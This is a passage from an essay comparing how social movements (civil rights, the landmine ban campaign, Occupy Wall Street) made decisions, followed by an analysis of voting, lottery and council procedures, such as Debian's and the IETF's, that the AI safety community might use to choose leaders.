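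These cases don't show that the two successful campaigns won because they had dissenters. Paul and Griffin wanted the same laws as the people they defied and disagreed mainly about tactics and timing, whereas many critics of USCAP wanted a different law, so a stronger rival campaign might have divided the support for any climate bill. Dissent can also create problems for the main campaign even when it succeeds, as when NAWSA's lobbyists had to calm Democrats whom Paul's campaign had infuriated.

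The campaigns also differed in how many chances they had. Suffragists lost two votes in the Senate and came back for a third. Supporters of same-sex marriage lost ballot measures in about 30 states before they won nationally, and had time to change their methods. USCAP spent years preparing for one favourable Congress, and the Democrats lost the House in November 2010.

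## Three movements with several leaders or none: civil rights, landmines and Occupy Wall Street

Nobody had authority over the whole of the American civil rights movement, the campaign that won a treaty against landmines in 1997, or Occupy Wall Street in 2011. The civil rights movement had several organisations whose leaders often distrusted each other. The landmine campaign had one demand and a tiny staff, and Occupy tried to have no leaders. Because these movements are famous, they can't show how often such arrangements succeed, and the same is true of the three centrally planned campaigns. They do show how a movement makes decisions when nobody can decide for everyone, and which decisions it never makes.

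### Four organisations against segregation

In the 1950s southern states still segregated schools and buses by law and kept most Black citizens from voting. Dobson (2014), in *Freedom Funders and the Civil Rights Movement*, describes four organisations that provided most of the movement's leadership:

- The National Association for the Advancement of Colored People (NAACP) was the oldest. It had a mass membership but rarely sent its members to protest, preferring lawsuits and, later, lobbying in Congress.
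- The Southern Christian Leadership Conference (SCLC), led by Martin Luther King Jr., worked through Black ministers who were willing to march and to bring their congregations.
- The Student Nonviolent Coordinating Committee (SNCC), made up mostly of Black southern students, led local sit-ins and voter registration drives.
- The Congress of Racial Equality (CORE) had Black and white members and could recruit students from the North.

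Nobody had assigned the groups these jobs, and they made decisions in very different ways. Time's 1963 portrait *The Big Five in Civil Rights* said the SCLC owed its existence almost entirely to King's inspirational qualities. SNCC distrusted that kind of leadership and tried to decide by consensus. Ella Baker, who ran the SCLC's office when the students founded SNCC in 1960, encouraged them to stay independent of King.

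That independence mattered in May 1961. CORE's Freedom Rides sent Black and white passengers through the South on interstate buses to test court rulings against segregated bus stations. In Alabama, one mob burned a bus and another beat riders in Birmingham, and CORE ended the trip. Students from Nashville, some of them SNCC members, then went to Birmingham and continued the rides against the wishes of the Kennedy administration. That autumn, federal regulators banned segregation in interstate bus stations. A single leader who shared CORE's judgement would probably have stopped the rides in Birmingham. That might also have prevented serious injuries, because another mob attacked the new riders in Montgomery.

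In Albany, Georgia, the organisations hindered each other. SNCC workers started organising there in 1961, local leaders then invited King, and the NAACP resented both. The police chief, Laurie Pritchett, arrested hundreds of marchers without public violence and sent them to jails in nearby counties, so reporters had few shocking scenes to describe. King left in August 1962 with almost no concessions. Rivalry between the organisations made it harder to negotiate with the city, but Pritchett's restraint might have defeated a united campaign too.

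Dobson argues that hundreds of local protests got the attention of federal lawmakers but did not give them one shared demand to meet. King supplied that demand after 1962, when he stopped bargaining with southern officials over the details of segregation and called for federal legislation to abolish it. He also chose the time and place of his own campaigns, expecting the other organisations to join once reporters arrived. In Birmingham in spring 1963, the police turned dogs and water cannon on children, and on 11 June President Kennedy said he would propose a civil rights bill, which Congress passed the following year.

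Dobson wrote for a group that wants foundations to give more money to organisations like these, so he had a reason to emphasise them over spontaneous protest. Foreign criticism, Kennedy's assassination and Lyndon Johnson's skill with Congress also helped the bill pass. Still, it seems right that the students created pressure, and that King and the NAACP's lobbyists had the means, which the students lacked, to turn it into law.

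### A council to divide the money

Birmingham also worsened the rivalry between the organisations. It had made King the country's best-known Black leader, and Roy Wilkins of the NAACP could expect the SCLC to collect most of the new donations. In June 1963 Stephen Currier, president of the Taconic Foundation, brought the leaders together with wealthy donors at a New York hotel. He proposed a Council for United Civil Rights Leadership, which would raise large gifts and divide them among the organisations. According to the historian Kirk, the aim was to avoid squabbles over funds.

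Seven organisations joined. The Council's first payments came to $565,000:

| Organisation | First payment ($) |
|---|---|
| NAACP | 125,000 |
| National Urban League | 125,000 |
| NAACP Legal Defense and Educational Fund | 100,000 |
| CORE | 100,000 |
| SCLC | 50,000 |
| National Council of Negro Women | 50,000 |
| SNCC | 15,000 |

Wilkins had largely devised the formula, which gave each organisation a share based on its existing budget. It rewarded the groups that already had money, as John Lewis of SNCC complained. Currier left the groups to work out the division among themselves, and the formula settled it even though none of them liked it much. SNCC had worried that the money would come with conditions, but Lewis later said that there weren't any.

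Some historians think the Council's donors also hoped to calm the movement by giving Wilkins and the Urban League's Whitney Young a regular chance to argue with the more militant leaders. James Farmer of CORE wrote that the "United" in the Council's name was "more a posture than a reality".

The Council did get its members to act together on some things. It helped arrange the March on Washington in August 1963, ruled out civil disobedience there and restricted marchers to approved slogans. Lewis softened his speech after other leaders objected to the draft. That October, King dropped his support for a boycott of Christmas shopping when the rest of the Council opposed it.

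But in summer 1964, Wilkins wanted to suspend demonstrations until after the presidential election because he feared they would help Barry Goldwater, who opposed the Civil Rights Act. The Rustin Center's *SNCC and CORE Reject Protest Moratorium at New York Strategy Meeting* records that the NAACP, the SCLC and the Urban League supported the pause, while SNCC and CORE refused. The Council couldn't make them agree. Johnson still won by a landslide, so SNCC and CORE's refusal did no obvious harm to his campaign.

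SNCC could afford to refuse because it had other donors. Its New York office raised nearly $60,000 in 1963 and $350,000 by October 1964, according to the SNCC Digital Gateway. The $350,000 was 23 times the Council's first payment to SNCC.

An earlier attempt to steer the movement with money had also failed. In 1961 Robert Kennedy, the attorney general, urged the groups to put less effort into protests and more into registering voters. He expected registration to provoke less violence and so ease the pressure on his brother's administration. Four foundations agreed to back the Voter Education Project, which offered the groups about $1 million over three years and covered a quarter of SNCC's budget in 1962. The groups took the money, registered voters and kept protesting. They knew the South better than Kennedy did and expected the registration drives to provoke at least as much violence as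 the sit-ins.

A donor had more influence over a group that relied heavily on it. *The Price of Civil Rights* links a large change in the NAACP's agenda earlier in the century to the priorities of the Garland Fund, then its biggest funder.

The Council raised about $1.6 million, but donations fell after the main civil rights laws passed, and its members argued over the Vietnam War. It dissolved in January 1967. It probably brought in money the groups would not otherwise have received, and it delayed some quarrels, but it never took charge of the movement's strategy.

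### Did the radicals help the moderates?

White donors who disliked one organisation's methods could give to another. The sociologist Herbert Haines used this choice to test the common belief that militants had damaged the movement by frightening its supporters. If they had, moderate groups should have lost outside income as the militants became more prominent. If the militants had helped moderate groups through a radical flank effect, that income should have risen.

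In *Black Radicals and the Civil Rights Mainstream* (1988), Haines collected figures on the outside income of seven civil rights organisations from 1952 to 1970. This income included government money and gifts from individuals, churches, unions, companies and foundations. He ranked the organisations from the National Urban League, the most moderate, to SNCC, the most radical. The moderates' outside income generally rose from 1957, and the whole movement's rose sharply during the 1960s, but the income of SNCC and CORE generally fell after 1965. Haines concluded that the radicals had increased the moderates' income.

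That conclusion is much stronger than the data justify. Morgan (1990), in *An Imperfect Assessment of Movement Flank Actions*, points out that 46% of the income figures were estimated or missing. It is also unclear how Haines chose his seven organisations. He argued that the Nation of Islam and the Black Panthers made moderates more acceptable, but he had no income figures for either group.

The moderates' income could have risen for reasons other than donors' fear of the radicals. Donors may have cared more about civil rights after seeing Birmingham on television. The Urban League ran employment and welfare programmes, so some of its gains may have come from Johnson's spending on poverty. The divergence in the groups' incomes after 1965 is better evidence, because rising interest in civil rights should have helped SNCC and CORE too. But both groups turned towards Black Power around that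 time, and SNCC pushed out its white members, so they may have lost donors who didn't then give to the moderates.

Haines also looked at the Civil Rights Act of 1964 and the Voting Rights Act of 1965. Congress passed both during a racial crisis, and both met long-standing demands of moderate organisations. Politicians may have preferred to bargain with Wilkins when the alternative was Malcolm X, the Nation of Islam's best-known speaker, who mocked integration and nonviolence. Malcolm X seems to have understood this. In Selma in February 1965, he told Coretta Scott King that white people might be more willing to listen to her husband if they saw the alternative.

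Chenoweth and Schock (2017) describe other cases in which radicals helped moderates. In the Texas women's movement, for example, moderates gained access to political elites by publicly distancing themselves from radicals. But when Chenoweth and Schock compared 106 mostly nonviolent campaigns, they found no general benefit from a simultaneous armed struggle. Campaigns alongside an armed struggle tended to have lower participation, which reduced their chance of success.

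"Radical" can describe a student who sits at a lunch counter until the police come, or someone who throws a firebomb. The violent protests of the late 1960s probably moved some white voters towards the Republicans, who promised law and order. The evidence that a radical flank helps a movement is therefore reasonable for peaceful lawbreaking in the early 1960s, but poor for violence.

### Where the new tactics came from

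Four students in Greensboro, North Carolina, started the wave of sit-ins in February 1960 by ordering coffee at a lunch counter that served only white people. Within weeks students were doing the same in dozens of southern cities. Freeman (1979) noted that the leaders of the major organisations had not planned the sit-ins but quickly saw their uses. A central body that reviewed new tactics might have approved the first sit-in, but the NAACP's lawyers would have had good reasons to object, because the students were inviting arrest under laws the courts had not yet struck down.

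Wang's *Tactical Innovation in Protest* found a similar pattern in data on more than 23,000 American protests between 1960 and 1995. Protesters with isolated or peripheral causes were more likely to use new tactics, while protests that brought different movements together tended to combine existing tactics in new ways. Activists outside the centre may have less to lose or less access to the usual methods.

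Movements need new tactics because their opponents learn to counter the old ones. McAdam (1983), in *Tactical Innovation and the Pace of Insurgency*, compared the contest between the civil rights movement and southern segregationists to chess. The movement lacked ordinary political power, so it needed forms of protest that gave it some bargaining strength. Each gave it an advantage only until the segregationists found a response. The movement went from bus boycotts to sit-ins, then to Freedom Rides and citywide campaigns such as the one in Birmingham. Pritchett's quiet arrests in Albany were one such response, and King chose Birmingham partly because its police commissioner, Bull Connor, was much less likely to copy them.

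McAdam found that activity tended to rise after a new tactic appeared and to fall as opponents adapted. He measured activity by counting entries in the New York Times index, which is an imperfect measure because newspapers tend to cover what is new. The fiftieth sit-in might get no article even if it was as large as the fifth. But his basic argument doesn't depend on exact counts, and the events in Albany fit it well.

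McAdam also thought the movement needed strong internal organisation to make use of these openings. Black churches and colleges gave the sit-ins places to recruit and train people, and established groups helped with lawyers and bail. Biggs and Andrews describe CORE, the SCLC and SNCC as activist networks, whereas the NAACP had a large membership. The movement seems to have benefited from having both, since students could try something the NAACP's national office would never have started, and the NAACP could still be handling court cases a year later.

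### One demand, many campaigns

The International Campaign to Ban Landmines began in October 1992, when six organisations met in New York. They were Handicap International from France, Medico International from Germany, the Mines Advisory Group from Britain, and three American groups: Human Rights Watch, Physicians for Human Rights and the Vietnam Veterans of America Foundation. They wanted to ban anti-personnel mines, which explode when somebody steps on or near them and can kill civilians decades after a war ends.

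Any organisation that supported the common demand could join. The campaign called for a complete ban on using, producing, stockpiling and transferring these mines, and for more money to clear them and help survivors. Members kept their own names, staff and budgets. By 1997 the campaign had over 1,000 member organisations in about 60 countries.

Jody Williams, its coordinator, worked for the American veterans' foundation, mostly from her home in Vermont, and kept the members informed by fax and later by email. A steering committee, at first made up of the founding groups, agreed on common positions. Neither she nor the committee could tell a national campaign how to persuade its government. In Paris, Handicap International built pyramids of shoes to represent lost limbs. Cambodian survivors collected signatures and spoke to diplomats. The veterans' foundation published an open letter to President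 Clinton from 15 retired senior officers, including Norman Schwarzkopf, who had commanded the coalition forces in the 1991 Gulf War.

A French charity worker, a Cambodian survivor and an American general could all repeat the demand, though they had little else in common. It also settled many decisions in advance, so when a government offered to ban only mines that did not deactivate themselves, campaigners could answer without meeting first. The drawback was that such a clear demand left out some related problems. The treaty the campaign wanted would not cover anti-vehicle mines or bind rebel armies, for example. Some of the campaign's members later helped create a separate organisation, Geneva Call, to persuade armed groups to give up mines.

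### How the treaty happened

The campaign first tried to strengthen an existing United Nations agreement on conventional weapons. Talks on the agreement worked by consensus, so any government could block a ban, and in May 1996 they produced only limited new restrictions. Meanwhile, campaigners had been building relationships with sympathetic governments, including those of Canada, Norway, Austria and Belgium. In October 1996 Canada invited countries that favoured a ban to Ottawa. At the end of the meeting, Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, surprised them by inviting them back to sign a treaty by the end of 1997.

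A single government could no longer block the treaty, because the rules for the negotiations in Oslo in September 1997 allowed a two-thirds majority to decide. Representatives of the campaign attended. The United States wanted an exception for Korea, another for certain mines that protected its anti-tank mines, and a delay. The other governments refused, and the United States withdrew its proposals and did not join the treaty. In December, 122 countries signed it.

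The United States, Russia, China, India, Pakistan, Israel, Iran and both Koreas never joined the treaty. They include several of the largest military powers and some of the countries with the largest stocks of mines. More than 160 countries joined, and they have destroyed over 55 million mines. But in 2025 Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland gave notice that they were leaving because of the threat from Russia.

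A loose network could win this partly because diplomats made the hard decisions. They chose the date and the voting rule, and they drafted the text. The campaign was also lucky. The Cold War had ended, many military officers thought mines were not worth the harm they did, and the Red Cross was also campaigning for a ban. Diana, Princess of Wales, walked through an Angolan minefield in January 1997, and her death the day before the Oslo talks opened drew enormous attention to the subject. It isn't clear that a more centralised campaign would have done worse under those conditions, though it would have struggled to recruit so many independent organisations with so few resources.

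Later campaigns give some further support to the model of one demand with many methods. The Cluster Munition Coalition, formed in 2003, helped to win a treaty against cluster bombs in 2008. The International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons, which began in 2007 and had 661 partner organisations by 2022, helped to win a treaty against nuclear weapons in 2017. But the United States, Russia and China rejected both treaties, and no country with nuclear weapons has joined the second. The model has worked fairly well for bringing willing governments together, but much less well for persuading the others.

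### The quarrel after the prize

In October 1997 the Norwegian Nobel Committee awarded the Peace Prize jointly to the campaign and to Williams. Each was to receive half of the roughly $1 million prize, but the campaign had no simple way to accept its share because it was not a legal entity and had no bank account.

Two of the campaign's leaders, Williams and Bobby Muller, quarrelled publicly over credit, the money and the campaign's future. Muller ran the veterans' foundation that had employed Williams. Other campaigners resented the attention one person was getting for the work of hundreds of groups. This was close to the star system Freeman's essay describes, except that a prize committee rather than a reporter had picked the star. Early in 1998 Williams gave up the coordinator's job and became one of the campaign's ambassadors.

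Members also had to decide whether an informal network could monitor a treaty for decades. They registered the campaign as a legal body, hired staff and set up the Landmine Monitor, whose researchers in many countries report on whether governments keep their promises. The campaign later merged its organisation with the Cluster Munition Coalition's, under a governance board. It had needed hardly any formal structure while everyone was working towards a signing ceremony, but it needed much more once it had money to divide and a job with no end date. Members would probably have found it easier to agree on that structure in 1995 than later, in front of the press.

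### General assemblies in Zuccotti Park

The Canadian magazine Adbusters proposed Occupy Wall Street in July 2011 and set 17 September as the start date. Its poster read "What is our one demand?", but the protesters never chose one. They camped in Zuccotti Park, near the New York Stock Exchange, and objected to the power of banks, the cost of the financial crisis and the gap between the richest 1% and everyone else. Their slogan was "We are the 99%". Within weeks people had set up similar camps in hundreds of cities.

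The main decision-making body in New York was the general assembly, a meeting in the park that anyone could join. A facilitator took proposals and called on speakers, and people used hand signals to show whether they agreed. Police did not allow loudspeakers without a permit, so the crowd repeated each speaker's words, phrase by phrase, for those further back. Participants looked for consensus. Anyone with a serious moral or safety objection could block a proposal, and if the objection remained, the proposal needed nine-tenths of the votes to pass.

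These rules protected minorities from a leader or a narrow majority, but they favoured people with free time, as in the groups Freeman described. A decision made on Tuesday could be reopened on Thursday by a different crowd. Working groups handled food, medical care, cleaning and the press, and their most active members became informal leaders.

In October 2011 John Lewis, a congressman who had once led SNCC, came to speak at Occupy Atlanta's assembly. Most of the crowd seemed to want to hear him, but one man objected that no person was more valuable than any other. The facilitator found no consensus to change the agenda, and Lewis left without speaking. He said afterwards that he wasn't offended. SNCC had also tried to work by consensus, but it had members, a staff and a chairman who could speak for it.

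The New York assembly also struggled with more ordinary matters. Neighbours complained about drumming, and the assembly could agree on quiet hours but had no good way to enforce them. Supporters gave more than $500,000, and the participants had to agree how to spend it. Late in October the assembly created a spokes council, where working groups would send rotating representatives to deal with practical matters, but the council soon had disputes too.

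#### Why Occupy made no demands

Some Occupy organisers refused on principle to make demands. They thought asking politicians for a law would legitimise a political system they considered corrupt, and that the camp should instead show how people could run things for themselves. Others thought specific demands would attract fewer people. A demand for bank regulation might bore somebody who had lost a house, while a general complaint about the 1% let that person join alongside people who wanted regulation.

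The assembly did adopt a declaration at the end of September. It listed grievances about foreclosures, bailouts, student debt and much else, and noted that the list was incomplete. A working group then proposed demanding a huge public employment programme, but the assembly didn't agree to it, and other protesters announced that the group did not speak for them. A mayor or senator who wanted to offer Occupy something therefore had no agreed demands to choose from and nobody to negotiate with.

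The police cleared the park on 15 November, after 59 days. Protesters in New York tried several times to start another camp, but none lasted.

### Unable to change tactics?

The sociologist Zeynep Tufekci thinks this weakness is common in protests organised online. In *Twitter and Tear Gas* (2017) she calls it a "tactical freeze". A movement grows quickly around one tactic, often occupying a square, and then can't change tactics, negotiate or agree on its next goal. She saw this herself in Istanbul in 2013, when protesters occupied Gezi Park. The government offered to talk, but the protesters had no accepted way to decide who should represent them or whether to take an offer.

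Tufekci's explanation is that people learn to work together by preparing a protest. The organisers of the 1963 March on Washington had to charter buses, plan lunches, find a good sound system and settle arguments between rival groups. This was tedious, but it gave them that experience and a way to make decisions. Like Chenoweth, Tufekci thinks that social media lets a movement skip this work, so the movement may face its first serious crisis with no practice at making decisions. A large crowd in 2011 was therefore a weaker sign of what a movement could do next than a crowd of the same size in 1963.

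This argument fits McAdam's account. Within two months, city governments learned how to remove the camps, and Occupy had no other tactic that most of its supporters would adopt. Civil rights groups had moved from one tactic to the next for years.

Parts of Occupy did change tactics, however. Some members defended families from eviction. A group called Occupy the SEC sent regulators a 325-page comment on a rule to limit risky trading by banks. Another group raised money to buy old debts cheaply and eventually cancelled about $32 million of them. In 2012 former occupiers organised food and volunteers for New Yorkers after Hurricane Sandy. Needing nobody's approval helped these groups start, but none could bring the original crowd along. Tufekci's point therefore seems more accurate if it is limited to the movement as a whole, since small groups within it could adapt.

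It is also unclear whether leaders would have saved the camps, since the police could have cleared the park whoever was in charge. A leader might have declared victory in early November and sent people home to organise in their own districts, or might have agreed to give up the encampment in return for very little.

### What Occupy left behind

Occupy got no law passed, so its defenders usually point to its effect on public debate. Politico counted 91 uses of "income inequality" in the American news media in the week before the protest began and nearly 500 in a week in early November. It is difficult to think of anything else that autumn that would have caused such a large increase. But some of the coverage was about Occupy itself and would have mentioned inequality only to explain what the protesters wanted.

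Occupy's effect on public opinion is uncertain. Pew found that 66% of Americans saw strong conflicts between rich and poor in December 2011, up from 47% in 2009. But the surveys were more than two years apart, unemployment was high throughout, and Pew had no survey from just before the protest. Some of the increase may have come before Occupy and helped it spread. Occupy does seem to have affected political language. President Obama used similar themes in a speech on inequality in December 2011, and "the 1%" is still a common phrase.

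Occupy also put many activists in touch with each other. Some of them later campaigned for debt relief and higher wages, and others for Bernie Sanders in 2016. A founder of the Sunrise Movement, a youth climate group, had taken part too. But Ruth Milkman, Stephanie Luce and Penny Lewis, who interviewed and surveyed participants for *Changing the Subject* (2013), found that many of the core organisers already had years of experience, and some of the activists Occupy is said to have trained had helped to train others there. Nobody seems to have tested Occupy's effect on later activism fairly, by comparing participants with similar activists who stayed at home.

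Tufekci accepted that Occupy had changed what people talked about. The disagreement is partly over how much that is worth if nobody turns it into policy. Unions, candidates and campaign groups could use the attention later, and some did, but Occupy had no say in which ones did or what they asked for.

### If the other side makes an offer

The three arrangements differ most clearly when an opponent offers part of what a movement wants in return for an end to its protests.

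With **several strong organisations**, each leader can make commitments for their own members. In 1964, Wilkins could agree to suspend demonstrations while SNCC and CORE carried on. The government gets only a partial truce, and the leaders may accuse each other of betrayal. But the movement can negotiate and keep up pressure at the same time, and one leader's mistake doesn't bind the others. The arrangement is expensive because every organisation needs its own staff and donors, and somebody also has to manage their rivalry.

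A **network with one demand** can refuse an offer that falls short of it without debating it first, and a coordinator with a fax machine can tell everyone within a day. Accepting a good compromise is much harder. The members joined to support a complete ban, and nobody has a mandate to settle for less, so trying to settle could split the network. The demand therefore has to be right from the beginning, and it helps if friendly governments can do the bargaining.

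If a movement has **no authorised decision-makers**, nobody can accept or refuse an offer on its behalf. An assembly can debate the offer, but a different crowd may reopen the question the next evening, and people who never attend have no reason to follow the result. The opponent may conclude that no concession will end the protest, and so wait or send in the police. Such a movement can still draw a crowd and change what people argue about, because it can do both without answering an offer.

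## How a leader could be chosen: procedures and experiments

Occupy's assemblies could count whoever was in the park that evening. Electing a leader for a year or more requires a fixed list of voters, which AI safety doesn't have. McAleese's figure of 1,100 full-time workers doesn't include most university academics, donors or unpaid campaigners. Whoever drew up the list might decide the result. If the organisers started with those 1,100 and added 2,000 volunteers who want a pause, the volunteers would outnumber everyone else. Without the volunteers, researchers and policy staff would have most of the votes.

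### Who gets a vote?

Weighting the votes doesn't avoid this argument. If votes depended on donations, Coefficient Giving could outvote everyone else. One vote per organisation would give a three-person group as much say as a company's whole safety team, and a large organisation could gain votes by splitting in two. The movement could also count donors, researchers and campaigners separately and require a majority in each group. Each group would then have a veto, and either researchers or campaigners would probably veto any candidate with a clear position on a pause.

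Outsiders can also join an electorate to change it. The Sierra Club, then the largest environmental advocacy group in the United States, had this problem in 2004. Anyone who paid $25 by the end of January could vote for five of the 15 seats on its board, and anyone with signatures from 360 members could run. According to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Hostile Takeover or Rescue?* (2004), only 8.7% of members, roughly 65,000 people, had voted the year before.

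Some candidates wanted the club to support lower immigration, because they thought population growth was harming the environment. Members had voted three to two in 1998 to stay neutral. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Election Becomes a Fight Over Sierra Club's Future*, the challengers would control eight of the 15 seats if they won all five open ones. Anti-immigration groups encouraged their supporters to join the club and vote. The Southern Poverty Law Center's *A 'Takeover' Timeline* lists hate groups that did the same, although the Center's own co-founder ran for the board to oppose the challengers. About 30,000 people joined in the two months before the deadline, compared with 22,000 a year earlier. The club's president, Larry Fahn, attributed the extra 8,000 to outside recruiting, but some of them may have joined to defend the existing leadership.

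The challengers lost badly. Nearly 23% of members voted, and Grist's *Sierra Club Members Reject Immigration-Focused Candidates* reports that the candidates backed by the old leadership got over 100,000 votes each, while the top challenger got just under 16,000. The following year, members voted 102,455 to 19,898 to stay neutral on immigration. But publicity protected the club more than its rules did. In a normal year, with 65,000 voters choosing among many candidates, a bloc of 16,000 would have come much closer to winning. The contest also drew press attention away from the club's environmental work. Fahn complained that reporters asked only about the club's internal fights when he wanted to talk about President Bush's environmental record.

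An AI safety election would be much easier to flood with recruits. If the field's 1,100 workers voted at the Sierra Club's usual rate, they would cast about 96 votes, so 100 recruits voting together could win a two-way contest. At $25 each, the recruits would cost $2,500. An opponent with a tiny fraction of Leading the Future's budget could afford that, and an AI company could register its own employees.

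Stricter rules keep outsiders out, but they also exclude newcomers. In 2004, Greenpeace let only 66 people elect its board, all of whom had been involved as staff or volunteers for at least six years. Its other 200,000 supporters had no vote. AI safety grew from about 400 full-time workers in 2022 to 1,100 in 2025, so a six-year rule would exclude at least 700 of them. The remaining voters would probably be the people most attached to the field's founding ideas.

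### Funders, surveys, votes and lots

A **funder** could avoid the problem by appointing a strategist. Coefficient Giving could probably approve the strategist's budget within weeks, and the strategist would have money from the first day. But the strategist would depend on the funder, and a group that the funder had refused a grant would have little reason to accept the appointment.

A **reputation survey** would ask a few hundred people whose strategic judgement they trusted most. It could identify respected people who would never campaign for a job. But it would also reward fame, and most respondents would know only a few of the candidates' decisions firsthand. The organisers would still have to choose whom to ask, which is already a weakness of the surveys of AI safety's leaders.

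If people **vote**, the counting method can change who wins. Suppose 100 voters are choosing among three candidates: a campaigner for a pause, a researcher who works closely with the AI companies, and a policy expert whom both camps can tolerate.

| Voters | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | Campaigner | Policy expert | Researcher |
| 35 | Researcher | Policy expert | Campaigner |
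| 25 | Policy expert | Divided | Divided |

If each person votes for one candidate, the campaigner wins with 40 votes, even though 60 people prefer the policy expert to the campaigner. The Condorcet method uses ranked ballots to compare the candidates in pairs. The policy expert wins under this method, beating the campaigner by 60 to 40 and the researcher by 65 to 35. Under approval voting, people can support as many candidates as they like, and the policy expert wins if enough people in the two larger camps also approve their second choice.

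Both methods seem to suit a movement with two hostile camps better than a single vote would. But they may favour somebody who has avoided saying anything controversial, and soon after taking office the policy expert would have to say whether the companies should stop.

An **elected council** doesn't need a single winner. With proportional voting, a camp with 30% of the votes gets about 30% of the seats, and the camps have to answer each other's arguments in meetings. A majority still decides whether to support a bill, so the losing side needs some reason to stay. Under **sortition**, the leader is chosen by lot, so nobody needs to campaign, but people may not follow a leader who got the job by luck. A movement can reduce that problem by instead drawing lots to pick the people who choose the leader.

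### The Debian Project Leader

Volunteers around the world build Debian, a free operating system. Its developers elect a leader every year. There were 1,039 developers in 2026, close to McAleese's figure for AI safety.

Under the constitution that Debian (2022) adopted, any developer can stand for leader. Nominations take a week, campaigning takes three weeks and voting takes two. Voters rank the candidates, and "None of the above" is always on the ballot. If that option wins, the election starts again. Enough voters must also rank a candidate above "None of the above". The minimum is one and a half times the square root of the number of developers, which was 49 in 2026. The project's secretary then compares every pair of candidates. If A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, the secretary ignores the defeat with the fewest votes behind it and checks again for a winner.

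The leader can appoint delegates, make urgent decisions, and decide any question for which nobody else is responsible. That last power would fill the gaps in responsibility that MacAskill complained about. But developers can refuse any task, even one from the leader. Delegates decide who may become a developer and whom to expel, and the leader can't reverse their decisions. A separate committee of up to eight people settles technical disputes.

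Debian's developers can also overrule or recall the leader by an ordinary majority. If ten developers propose to overrule a decision, they can put it on hold until a quick vote settles whether it should take effect before the main vote. The rules also discourage the leader from using the post to promote personal views. The leader is therefore closer to a coordinator than to a strategy owner, who would need views on strategy to be of much use.

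Debian (2026) reports that turnout fell from 60% in 1999, when the project had only 347 developers, to a low of 28% in 2016, and was 33% in 2026. Sruthi Chandran was the only candidate in 2026, whereas Debian (2025) listed four the year before. Linuxiac's *Debian Names a New Leader for the Project* (2026) reports 289 votes for her and 50 for "None of the above". Low turnout may mean that developers are content, or that they don't expect a leader with so little power to affect them. But a yearly election is a weaker check when voters have nobody else to choose. AI safety might also lack candidates, since MacAskill saw no obvious one even for effective altruism.

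Debian also has other organisations hold its assets, without giving them any say over what it does. An elected leader of AI safety would start in a field where the organisations that hold the money also have a say over what gets done.

### The IETF's random selectors

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes technical standards for the internet, is another loosely defined community. Many of its participants work for rival companies that would benefit from controlling it. Each year it draws ten people by lot to form a nominating committee, which fills the open leadership posts without a general election.

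Kucherawy, Hinden and Livingood describe how this works in *IAB, IESG, IETF Trust, and IETF LLC Selection, Confirmation, and Recall Process*. The president of the Internet Society, a related organisation, appoints a chair, who runs the committee but has no vote on candidates. Volunteers enter the draw, and no more than two of the ten selected can have the same main employer. The committee then collects nominations, asks the community for confidential comments, and chooses one person from outside the committee for each post. Another body must confirm each choice, and if it rejects one, the committee must find somebody else. About half of the main leadership posts are filled each year, mostly for two-year terms.

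Candidates aren't supposed to campaign or encourage public statements of support. This favours people who are good at the job over people who are good at getting elected. Colleagues can also tell the committee privately that a candidate treats people badly. The disadvantage is that most participants never learn why the committee preferred one person to another.

Anyone can check that the draw was fair, because the chair must publish the list of volunteers and the method in advance. The method must use random data that nobody can know until the day of the draw. *NomCom 2026-2027 Volunteer Selection Process* (Mishra, 2026) named four lotteries, in New Zealand, the United States, Europe and Australia, whose winning numbers would determine that year's committee. The committee had 14 posts to fill.

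*Nominating Committee Eligibility* (Duke, 2023) gives three ways to qualify for the IETF's draw: attending three of the last five meetings, in person or online; having recently served as chair or secretary of a working group; or having written at least two of the IETF's published documents in the past five years. AI safety could adapt this by admitting people who had worked in the field for a year, published two relevant papers or attended several conferences. People would still disagree about what counts as working in the field, for example whether every engineer at Anthropic does.

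Duke calculated that if 300 genuine volunteers enter the draw, an attacker needs 365 of their own for an even chance of getting at least six of the ten seats. Because each employer is limited to two seats, three organisations would have to conspire, and they would need 771 volunteers between them. It also takes at least eight months to qualify by attending meetings, so other participants would have time to notice hundreds of strangers. But one person could attend online under several names, which would be hard to detect.

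A lottery can represent only the people who volunteer. *NomCom 2026-2027 Confirmed 10/10 Volunteers* (Mishra, 2026) lists ten people, six of whom worked for makers of network equipment: two for Huawei and one each for Cisco, Ericsson, Nokia and ZTE. A draw of ten can also be unrepresentative by chance. A camp with 30% of a large pool would get no seats in about 3% of draws and a majority in about 5%, while a camp with 10% would get no seats in about a third.

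The limit per employer would also be less effective in AI safety. Redwood Research and METR are separate employers, but their staff talk to each other at Constellation, and Redwood gets money from Coefficient Giving. A limit of two people per main funder would partly address these ties, but Coefficient's grantees would then get at most two of the ten seats, even if they made up most of the field.

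The IETF also has defined jobs for its committee to fill and established bodies to confirm the choices, while AI safety has neither. A randomly drawn committee could search for a strategy owner, but somebody would first have to define the job, and much of the dispute is about what the job should be.

### What people have proposed

A commenter on the 2026 essay that called for formal leaders suggested that an elected body should have a clearly defined mandate, short terms that somehow reflected the speed of AI progress, and representatives of different subgroups. To find the subgroups, the commenter suggested that organisers survey people's views, or collect them from LessWrong, and use a statistical method such as k-means clustering, which puts people with similar views in the same group. They would produce ten such groupings, each with perhaps five groups, and members would discuss which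 grouping seemed most reasonable. The groups would then choose representatives to a parliament or board.

This would at least give a minority a seat without requiring it to win a general election. But the groups would depend heavily on the survey questions. A survey with ten questions about technical research and one about a pause would mostly divide researchers from each other, and might put supporters and opponents of a pause in the same group. Someone also has to choose the number of groups, because k-means takes that number as an input. People could game the method by answering like members of a small group whose seat would be easier to win. Voters could avoid some of these problems by forming their own parties in a proportional election, as they do in many countries.

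A post on the Effective Altruism Forum put the leaders' poll questions to ordinary members and asked whether the leaders' meetings described earlier should include independent people who didn't meet the usual criteria. These people could be chosen by karma (the score users get from votes on their posts), by a panel, or by an election on the forum, which the post leaned towards. This seems one of the easier proposals to try, since a few elected guests could report back without having power over anyone, although the voters would be the same heavy internet users MacAskill worried about.

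In 2023, the philosopher Michael Plant responded to MacAskill with a more ambitious proposal. He argued that a central service need not be centrally controlled, and that the more people depend on a service, the more widely its control should be shared. He wanted the Centre for Effective Altruism to become a society whose members paid fees and elected its officers, as the American Philosophical Association's members do. The society would run conferences and other shared services, but donors would remain free to spend their money as they liked.

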